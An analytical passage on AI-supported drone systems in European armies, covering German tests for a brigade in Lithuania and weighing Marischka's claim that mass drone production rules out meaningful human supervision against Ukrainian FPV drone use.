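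European armies are also preparing for a larger war. Spartanat's *Test of an AI-powered drone network* (2026) reported in April that the German army wants to give its 45th Armoured Brigade in Lithuania an AI-supported reconnaissance and strike system by 2027. Tests at the Ohrdruf training area linked various drones and loitering munitions, with positive results. This is close to the practice Reisner described in his 2021 report for the Austrian army, where he observed that in many conflicts international forces no longer began an operation until unmanned systems had set up a reconnaissance screen. He thought this mattered most for land forces, which are the most directly exposed, and saw a particular challenge for the armed forces of small states.

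Marischka, in *Krieg, KI und Kontrollverlust*, sees a greater danger in proposals for an AI-controlled drone swarm along the border between NATO and Russia. The companies involved say they are building capacity for thousands or tens of thousands of drones a month. Marischka concludes that the companies can no longer intend a person to steer or meaningfully supervise each drone. Production figures alone don't support that conclusion. Ukraine planned to buy up to a million FPV drones in 2024, or more than 80,000 a month, and pilots flew most of them. They could do so because an army uses up its drones over weeks and a pilot can fly several in a day. Marischka's inference is much stronger if the drones have to take off together in the first hour of an attack, since no army keeps thousands of pilots waiting at a quiet border.
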